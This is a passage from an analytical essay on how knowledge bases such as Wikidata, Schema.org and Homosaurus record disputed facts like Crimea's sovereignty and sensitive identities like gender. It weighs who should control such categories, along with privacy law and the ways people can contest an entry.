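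The gap is probably real, but it has two innocent explanations. The RKD collects old attributions on purpose, while Wikidata's volunteers may only enter the current one. The study also counted an attribution as discarded only if a plain query would omit it, so two rival attributions with equal rank would both count as current.

Where editors did use the tools, they used them inconsistently. They recorded some discarded attributions as deprecated and others as normal statements ranked below a preferred one. The three qualifiers that explain a statement's status had hundreds of values, including "text exceeds character limit", and only 101 clearly expressed doubt or disagreement. For one anonymous 18th-century book, an editor had entered the author as "no value", which means that nobody wrote it, instead of "unknown value".

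Reasons are even scarcer. Editors explained about half of the deprecated statements about cultural works, but only two of the 2.8 million about stars. In the random sample, 1.2% had a reason. An earlier count on Wikimedia Phabricator found about 50,000 deprecated statements in all of Wikidata, of which about 400 (0.8%) had a reason. Deprecation has become far more common since then, but explanations are still almost as rare.

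One editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users do not notice Wikidata's ranks, and that many delete a wrong statement when they should deprecate it. Others then have to repair the damage by hand. Di Pasquale and colleagues also note that a reference showing that a claim is disputed can be rarer than a reference for a plain fact.

### Fewer choices for editors

The study's remedy is to simplify the system in five steps, from light cleaning to changes in how Wikidata works:

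1. Require a reason for every preferred or deprecated rank.
2. Require a qualifier on every other statement that is not plain fact.
3. Add a scale of five or seven steps for how certain a statement is, from "not accepted" to "accepted".
4. Remove words such as "possibly" from the existing qualifiers, since the new scale would cover them.
5. Allow only a few combinations of ranks. Where one view has won, it would be preferred and its rivals deprecated. Where there is no dispute, every statement would have normal rank. Where rival views are equally strong, all would have normal rank and a plain query would return none of them.

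Requiring reasons is the most clearly useful step, and software could add most of the reasons to the star data, where one explanation may cover thousands of measurements. The proposals suit paintings better than territory. A certainty scale makes sense for a portrait that is probably by Rembrandt, but there is no doubt about which army is in Crimea or which governments reject the annexation, so "probable" would misdescribe both claims.

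The restricted ranks would also stop editors from marking Ukraine's claim to Crimea as preferred while leaving Russia's at normal rank, which is the mildest way to favor one claim. Editors would have to deprecate Russia's claim or rank the two equally, and equal ranks would leave every plain query without an answer.

### Does recording every view avoid taking a side?

A database that records all the views without endorsing any can still offend both sides, because even the word "disputed" is contested. In *World map must display Crimea as Ukraine*, a support thread for the charting program Metabase (unrelated to the Wikimedia knowledge base of that name), a contributor objected that Crimea is "not disputed, it's temporarily occupied". Silicon UK reports that the Russian member of parliament Anatoly Sidyakin asked a regulator to review a map on Russian Wikipedia because it marked Crimea as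 disputed.

Someone also has to decide whose views count. Ukraine and Russia both claim Crimea, but its parliament declared independence shortly before Russia annexed it, and a complete record might include that short-lived state. A field that accepts only countries cannot include the Crimean Tatars, who regard the peninsula as their homeland.

The more serious problem is false balance, or giving two claims equal prominence when their support is very unequal. The General Assembly's resolution passed by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, but a list of "Ukraine, Russia" doesn't show that difference. Russia's government could answer that the wishes of Crimea's residents matter more than a UN vote, so even counting supporters requires a judgment about whose support matters.

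False balance is easier to avoid where evidence can settle the question. Wikidata gives the Earth's age as a plain fact and mentions Young Earth creationism only in a qualifier. Listing a few thousand years as an equal second value would mislead readers, even though both values would have sources. For Crimea, evidence can establish who controls the territory and who recognises that control, but not whether control or recognition should determine its country.

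Defenders of attribution reasonably reply that an attributed claim can at least be checked. Anyone can look up whether Ukraine claims Crimea or how a country voted at the UN, and correct the record if it is wrong. No document could settle "Crimea, country, Russia" in the same way, because people disagree about what the statement means. Ford and Graham's complaint about the Jerusalem panel was largely that readers could no longer check its claims.

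However, a list of attributed positions could favour Russia even if every entry were accurate, because an editor could include every government that accepts the annexation and leave out all those that reject it. Attribution therefore works best with a published rule on whose positions the database includes, so that people can notice missing entries as well as incorrect ones.

### Users who need one answer

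A map has to draw the border somewhere, even when a database records both claims. Many programs take their borders from Natural Earth, a free map dataset. It has shown Crimea as part of Russia since version 4 in 2017, according to *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset* (2024). The maintainers of Superset, a charting program, had not wanted this border and removed it once someone told them about it.

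Natural Earth's policy is to show who controls a territory. The rule is coherent and useful to someone who needs to know whose officials are at a checkpoint. But most people who draw a world map are probably not thinking about who controls each territory, and they may not know that they have accepted a rule.

In *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, the Ukrainian software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky traces how this default spreads to mapping software and AI tools. Natural Earth's entry for Crimea lists Russia as the sovereign, although a neighbouring line has the Ukrainian regional code. He reports that the four most popular mapping packages that use the data have more than 20 million downloads a week. When he asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to make a map of Europe, all three produced maps that showed Crimea as part of Russia. Two AI coding tools also added Crimea's population to Russia's total.

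Dobrovolsky attributes the result to Russian "propaganda" infecting digital infrastructure, but his account of Natural Earth suggests a simpler cause, that developers copied a default without examining it. He wants open-source projects to follow international law. If they did, Russian users would object instead. The Moscow Times reports that the Russian and Ukrainian foreign ministries have both already criticised map makers over how they show Crimea.

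Since version 5, Natural Earth has also offered borders drawn from different countries' points of view. These help developers who already know about the problem. But changing an existing system can take a lot of work. The Russian statistics service liveinternet.ru had listed Crimea as a separate state, and Silicon UK quotes German Klimenko of the service as saying that moving Crimea to Russia would mean reworking the entire database.

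For new projects, mapping software could require developers to choose between "borders by control" and "borders by international recognition" before drawing anything. This would add a step to what is now a few lines of code, and many developers would choose without much thought, but a reader who objected to the map could at least find out which rule produced it.

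## Who should decide

Labelling a map "borders by control" shows readers which rule it follows, but somebody still has to choose the rule. For knowledge bases, that person may be a volunteer, committee member, official or company employee.

### How decisions are made now

Anyone can propose a new property for Wikidata. The proposer fills in a template with reasons and examples, and other editors discuss the proposal and vote "support" or "oppose". If they agree, an editor with special rights creates the property. Roszkowski (2024), in *Navigating change*, divides this process into initiation, knowledge work and closure. Most ontology projects give subject experts and engineers separate jobs, but Wikidata has no jury of experts to propose or decide on changes, although its community has detailed rules on who may do what.

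For *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023) collected every public discussion on Wikidata up to November 2021, including 10,009 about proposed properties. On average, five editors wrote eight posts about a proposal, and two or three votes were often enough to decide it. A few people can therefore create a field that editors and bots later fill in for millions of items.

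Deleting a property takes much longer, partly because other projects come to rely on it. In one discussion, an editor warned that Hungarian Wikipedia used the property to display people's citizenship and would need a replacement before it was deleted.

The researchers also read 69 discussions closely and judged 21 of them controversial. Of the 21, 13 ended without consensus, compared with 18 of the other 48. Participants most often argued by citing a similar case or an existing policy, which favours people who know Wikidata's past decisions. A quarter of the participants in controversial discussions made one or two reasonable points and then left, while about 2% argued persistently and were ignored.

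The percentages are rough, because one person coded the discussions and there were only 21. When a proposal fails for lack of consensus, the schema usually stays as it was. This helps explain why "sex or gender", which editors created after two days, has survived more than a decade of objections.

Schema.org, the vocabulary for labelling web pages, used to have a more formal structure. *About Schema.org* describes a steering group with members from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex, a representative of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and a few individual contributors. According to *How We Work*, the group reviewed each new version, which went live if nobody raised concerns within ten business days.

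That account is now out of date. W3C's *Relationship between CG and Schema.org* (last edited 30 October 2026) explains that, as of 2026, Google runs the project directly and has ultimate control because it owns the domain name. People outside Google can still contribute, but according to the page, asking for a new term is usually "counterproductive" unless some application will use it. A group that wants Schema.org to list a third gender would therefore benefit from finding an application that would use the term.

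Standards bodies vary in how much they let outsiders propose changes. The agency that maintains the ISO country codes mostly follows the UN. The World Health Organization invites proposals for its classification of diseases, and its *User Guide* explains how to suggest adding, deleting or moving an entry.

Companies make decisions about their own knowledge graphs in private. For *Semantic Media* (Iliadis, Ford and colleagues, 2022), Iliadis interviewed ten people who had built data models at large internet companies. They described frustrations, failures, and a messy combination of standards and software behind products that look simple to users. Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they are some evidence that not every odd category in a company's product reflects a deliberate policy.

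### The community of editors

Wikidata's editors have a good claim to decide because anyone can join them. Their discussions and edits are public, and a later editor can reopen a bad decision. People who dislike a category in a private company's knowledge graph usually can't find out who chose it, let alone take part in the choice.

But not everyone who is allowed to take part is able to. Koutsiana and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that 2% of registered editors made 95% of the edits. In *Wikidata*, an essay for the campaign group Whose Knowledge?, Zwick-Maitreyi (2023) argues that people in poorer countries have less time for unpaid work online. Even a project set up to include them, Reimagining Wikidata from the Margins, found that lack of time was a major constraint. Those who do take part often struggle to meet the rules on sources, because a few companies in rich countries dominate publishing.

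Zwick-Maitreyi also asks who benefits. In a study the essay cites, more than 70% of Wikidata's contributors did not know what others used their work for. Technology companies can profit from that work without paying the contributors.

Defenders of the community can reply that it could improve. *Talking Wikidata* (2024) recommends mentors, message templates and clearer instructions to keep newcomers involved. These would help people who find the process confusing, but not those who lack the time. For properties that describe people, editors could also require a longer discussion, more than three votes and a notice to organisations that represent those affected. An organisation could then send one informed person to the discussion, instead of relying on its members to notice the proposal.

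### Subject experts and standards bodies

Some questions need specialist knowledge. A pathologist can judge far better than a random group of volunteers whether two names refer to the same disease, and a standards body can apply the answer consistently for decades.

Librarians tried this approach for gender. In 2016 a task group of the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, a network of libraries that share records, recommended a Library of Congress vocabulary and told cataloguers to rely on how people identify themselves. Lindsey, Kuriger Suiter and Hanselman summarise the criticism in *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms* (2022). Kalani Adolpho objected that most cataloguers lack the cultural knowledge to record gender, and that dividing everyone into cisgender and transgender imposes a Western distinction on other societies. Thomas Whittaker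 doubted that cataloguers could keep records accurate as people's identities changed.

Experts also bring their profession's assumptions to their decisions. The WHO classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1990. Its current classification, adopted in 2019, moved the diagnosis for trans people out of the chapter on mental disorders. Critics of expert rule can point to the decades of harm before these changes, while defenders can answer that the WHO made the changes through its own revision procedure.

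Lindsey and colleagues also cite a proposal by Long and others that people who write a standard should publish their assumptions with it. This would at least show outsiders which parts of the standard rest on evidence and which on a choice.

### Elected governments

Voters can remove a government, but not a standards committee or a search company. Official categories also have legal consequences, so it makes sense for people with a democratic mandate to choose them. If a parliament has decided who counts as a citizen, database designers would need a good reason to use a different definition.

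Governments disagree about legal gender, which creates a difficulty for a worldwide knowledge base. Since November 2024, adults in Germany have been able to change their registered gender by making a declaration. In April 2025, the UK's Supreme Court ruled that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refers to biological sex. Lindsey and colleagues cite a 2020 report that at least 47 UN member states did not allow people to change their legal gender at all. A database that followed national law could therefore classify two trans women with similar lives differently because of their nationalities.

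Governments are also parties to many of the disputes, as with Crimea and Jerusalem, and a change of government can reverse a category. Congress and the president have each influenced Library of Congress headings, one toward keeping an established name and the other toward replacing one. Some governments punish people for being gay or trans, so letting them control the fields for sexual orientation and gender could put people in danger.

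Editors can avoid much of this by giving governments a more modest role, attributing a legal status to the country that granted it, with the date. But for a living person, even a statement that Germany registered them as female in 2024 might reveal something they would rather keep private.

### The people described

The people described in a database know things about themselves that no editor, expert or official does, and they suffer most if an entry exposes or misdescribes them. These are the reasons for self-identification, the rule that a record should follow a person's own account of their gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

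Wikidata is strictest about this for sexual orientation, where it requires an "unambiguous" statement from the person. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* looked up people profiled by the LGBTQ Religious Archives Network, an online archive. Among those with a Wikidata item, excluding heterosexual and cisgender allies, only 18.4% had a queer orientation or a gender other than male or female recorded there. Some of the rest may never have made an unambiguous statement. For others, a suitable source may exist that nobody has added. The rule helps protect people from being outed, but it also excludes those who prefer to leave their identity ambiguous.

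People may also want the field to stay empty. CASTAC's *Toward a Linked Data Approach to Shifting Identities and Null Values* (2025), an essay on an anthropology blog, argues that resisting classification is not a failure and that blank values can have their own meaning. But another editor or bot may later fill in a blank field. A value such as "prefers not to say" would prevent that, but it could expose people if mainly those with something to hide used it. A safer design would let editors lock a blank field without showing why.

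Communities can also write their own vocabularies. Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ terms, has had an editorial board since 2016. St-Amour et al. (2026) describe the board as eight to ten queer and trans information professionals and academics who met monthly to review terms. Anyone can suggest a change, and the board considers suggestions every quarter, according to Homosaurus' *Contact Us* page. In summer 2024 the board decided to move to a community ownership model. Homosaurus attributes the decision to the vocabulary's growth and translation into other languages.

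For Indigenous peoples, the best-known statement of this approach is the CARE principles. Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) explains that the alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about the qualities of the data. CARE is about the people behind it, and its four letters stand for:

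- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: they should have power over data about them.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how it supports Indigenous self-determination.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The second principle applies most directly to schemas. It is that Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies should determine how they "are represented and identified within data", as quoted in UMass' *Indigenous Data Governance*. That would include their names, their lands and the classes they belong to. This principle is hard to reconcile with Wikidata's open licence, because a people could persuade editors to change an entry but could not withdraw copies others had already made.

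### Who speaks for a divided group

The main objection to giving a group control over how it is categorized is that its members may disagree. Lindsey and colleagues cite Erin Baucom's observation that LGBTQ people do not always agree on terminology. Hijras and multiracial Americans also disagree among themselves, and feminists disagree about trans women.

A people's own government doesn't always settle who belongs to that people. In 2007, Cherokee Nation voters removed citizenship from most of the Freedmen, the descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved. A US court upheld the Freedmen's rights in 2017, and in 2021 the Nation's own supreme court struck the words "by blood" from the Nation's constitution. A knowledge base that followed the 2007 vote would have listed most Freedmen as non-citizens.

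The best approach is to record the Cherokee Nation's claim and the person's separately, as with the rival claims about Taiwan. An editor can state that the Nation lists someone as a citizen, with dates, and that the person identifies as Cherokee, with a source. This works less well for women or gay people, who have no governing body. A board like Homosaurus's can choose respectful terms, but its eight to ten professionals can't claim to have consulted everyone those terms describe. The board can keep rival terms in the vocabulary and explain who uses each.

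### What libraries and archives do

In May 2021, Lindsey and colleagues surveyed staff at libraries, archives and museums about how they recorded personal details on open platforms such as Wikidata. They received 126 responses and kept 73, excluding people who were not working on such projects or did not finish the survey. Of the 73, 56 came from the United States. Academic libraries were the most common employer.

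Fifty-one respondents answered the question about policies on recording gender, ethnicity, race or sexual orientation for living people:

| Policy | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Written only | 11 |
| Informal only | 19 |
| Both | 9 |
| None | 12 |

Of the 51 people who answered, 39 had some kind of policy, but only 20 had one in writing. The true share with a policy may be lower, because people without one had less reason to answer. If everyone who skipped the question had none, the share would fall from 76% to 53%.

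The survey reveals little about what these policies contained. Respondents most often said they drew on the practices of their professional community. One described an informal policy of entering only male, female or non-binary in Wikidata, because recording someone as a "transgender man" seemed "like a hot mess". This policy avoids outing trans people, but the respondent's stated reason was that Wikidata's options were poor.

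Twenty-two respondents recorded sex or gender, four recorded sexual orientation, and nineteen recorded none of the listed details. The article also states that less than a quarter of respondents got such information from the person described, but this seems to be a miscalculation. Twenty-two respondents did so, which is 19% of the 114 boxes ticked but at least 30% of respondents. Most institutions still evidently relied on other sources, such as library files and websites.

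Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the safest practice is to leave these details out for living people. They recommend that institutions that do include them ask the person, cite a source for every statement and add a question about identity to donor forms. The question would be easy to add and would work well for archives, which often deal directly with the people whose papers they hold, but it would be of little help to a volunteer adding a thousand foreign politicians.

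### The companies that run the products

Companies know what their users search for, and a schema that no product uses has little effect. In a 2014 discussion about how to govern Schema.org, a Yandex employee who posted as chaals wrote that the vocabulary would never have spread so widely if search engines had not planned to use it. A company can also fix an error in an afternoon, while a committee might discuss it for months, and the public knows whom to blame if the company doesn't fix it.

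Critics answer that blame has little effect on a company with no strong rivals. Story Needle's *Time to End Google's Domination of Schema.org* points out that Google bought Freebase, a potential competitor, in 2010 and launched Schema.org the next year with two smaller search engines. The article adds that competition in search had since declined, and that a Google employee proposed Schema.org's public discussion group and then became its chair. An academic paper summarised in The Living Library's *One Schema to Rule Them All* calls Schema.org a gatekeeper of data on the web.

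Schema.org's licence allows anyone to copy and change the vocabulary, but this helps people who want to build something of their own more than it helps those who object to what Google shows. Website owners add the labels so that search engines will read them, and a rival version with better gender categories would be of little use to them unless Google's software recognised it.

### Legal limits

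European law limits what any of the five can decide about living people. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin or concerns their sexual orientation, among other sensitive subjects, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions apply when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the information. Others cover archives and research, and countries can make further exceptions to protect journalism and free expression.

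Wikidata's rule on sexual orientation is close to the second exception, since it allows a living person's orientation to be recorded only if they have stated it themselves. Its rule on ethnicity fits less well, because it also accepts agreement among scholars. The GDPR does not apply to data about people who have died.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not list gender as sensitive data, but gender can reveal sexual orientation, which is listed. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, that publishing a partner's name can disclose sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. By the same reasoning, a "spouse" statement combined with both partners' "sex or gender" values could be sensitive data even if the sexual orientation field is empty.

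The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In March 2025 the court applied this right to a trans man with refugee status whom Hungary had registered as female. It held that the authorities could ask for reasonable evidence of his gender identity but could not insist on proof of surgery. The case concerned a government register. For a Wikidata item, it's less clear whether the American foundation that hosts it, the volunteer who made the edit, or both would have to comply.

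AI laws add only limited requirements for knowledge graphs. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to check their training, validation and testing data for bias. This includes any knowledge graph used to train the system. If the system only looks up facts in the graph, the graph is not training data, but the provider must still manage the risks and accuracy of the system as a whole.

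The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, have a similar gap. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the European Commission's template excludes data that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from it. A California law in force since January 2026 likewise concerns training data. A July 2025 executive order requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier might change its data sources to comply, but the order sets no rules for knowledge bases. Data protection law therefore remains the more direct limit on a knowledge base that a model only retrieves from.

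### Accuracy or consent

The five answers differ most when a statement about a person is true but the person doesn't want it published. Editors and experts tend to check whether a reliable source supports it, while supporters of self-identification ask whether the person agreed. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer complete data, and governments may require disclosure in one setting and forbid it in another.

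Under Wikidata's guidance on properties that may violate privacy, such as "medical condition", editors should leave out a statement about a living person unless it is widespread public knowledge or the person has openly supplied it. The board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikidata, also urges editors in its *Resolution* on living people to consider human dignity and privacy when they add or remove information.

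A knowledge base should usually record a person's ethnicity, sexual orientation or whether they are trans only with their consent, because a mistaken omission does less harm than an unwanted disclosure. The argument for requiring consent is much weaker for what people do in public office. For example, a minister who conceals a second citizenship that the law forbids has no good reason to demand that the citizenship be left out.

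### One schema or several

A company that answers questions from around the world wants one schema, and so do most standards bodies. *Semantic Web Practices* traces the disagreement over using a single schema to an old division in computer science between "neat" and "scruffy" approaches. Neat systems have consistent definitions that work everywhere, while scruffy systems do a particular job in a particular setting, and their builders accept that they may not fit with others.

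Communities that want control over their own description generally need the second approach, but schemas diverge quickly. According to *Policies specific to people* in LGBTdb, a separate knowledge base on LGBT subjects, editors should make each real person an instance of "human person" and are encouraged to add classes for other things that sources call them, such as "gay rights activist". Wikidata records such roles under "occupation" instead, so a query written for one would miss people in the other.

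Linking schemas can reduce the problem. Wikidata has a property that connects its items to Homosaurus terms, so a library can use the community's wording and still find related data. But somebody has to decide which terms match. For example, linking "Trans women" in Homosaurus to "transgender female" in Wikidata connects a term that falls under "Women" to a value that combines gender with being trans. A shared schema is worth the loss of nuance for dates, places of birth and other facts that people describe similarly. For identities, linked vocabularies are probably better, as long as people can see and correct the links.

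### How to contest an entry

Someone who objects to an entry has very different options depending on where it is:

| Where | What the person can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Edit the item, start a discussion or open a request for comment | Other editors |
| Homosaurus | Suggest a change | The editorial board |
| WHO disease classification | Submit a proposal | The WHO |
| Schema.org | Raise the matter in the project's public code repository | Google |
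| A company's private graph | Send feedback | The company |
| Personal data covered by the GDPR | Request correction or deletion | The organisation, then a regulator or court |

Wikidata looks the most open of these, but an ordinary person may find it hard to have an objection considered. Koutsiana and colleagues report that only 0.02% of items had a discussion page and that 95% of items had only one editor. Someone who leaves a note on the item about them may wait a long time for anyone to read it. For larger disputes, Wikidata's *Requests for comment* directs people to discuss the matter at length elsewhere first. An uninvolved editor can then close the request after about 30 days, with or without a consensus.

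Unlike the voluntary procedures, the GDPR guarantees a deadline. An organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and a person who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to a regulator. Whether or not European law requires it, knowledge bases could similarly offer everyone a named contact, a reply within a month and a written reason for any refusal.

Even after a successful appeal, copies of the data may remain uncorrected. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A hospital can usually list those recipients, but Wikidata lets anyone download its contents without giving a name. Its editors could correct a person's recorded gender and have no way to tell a developer who had already copied the old value.
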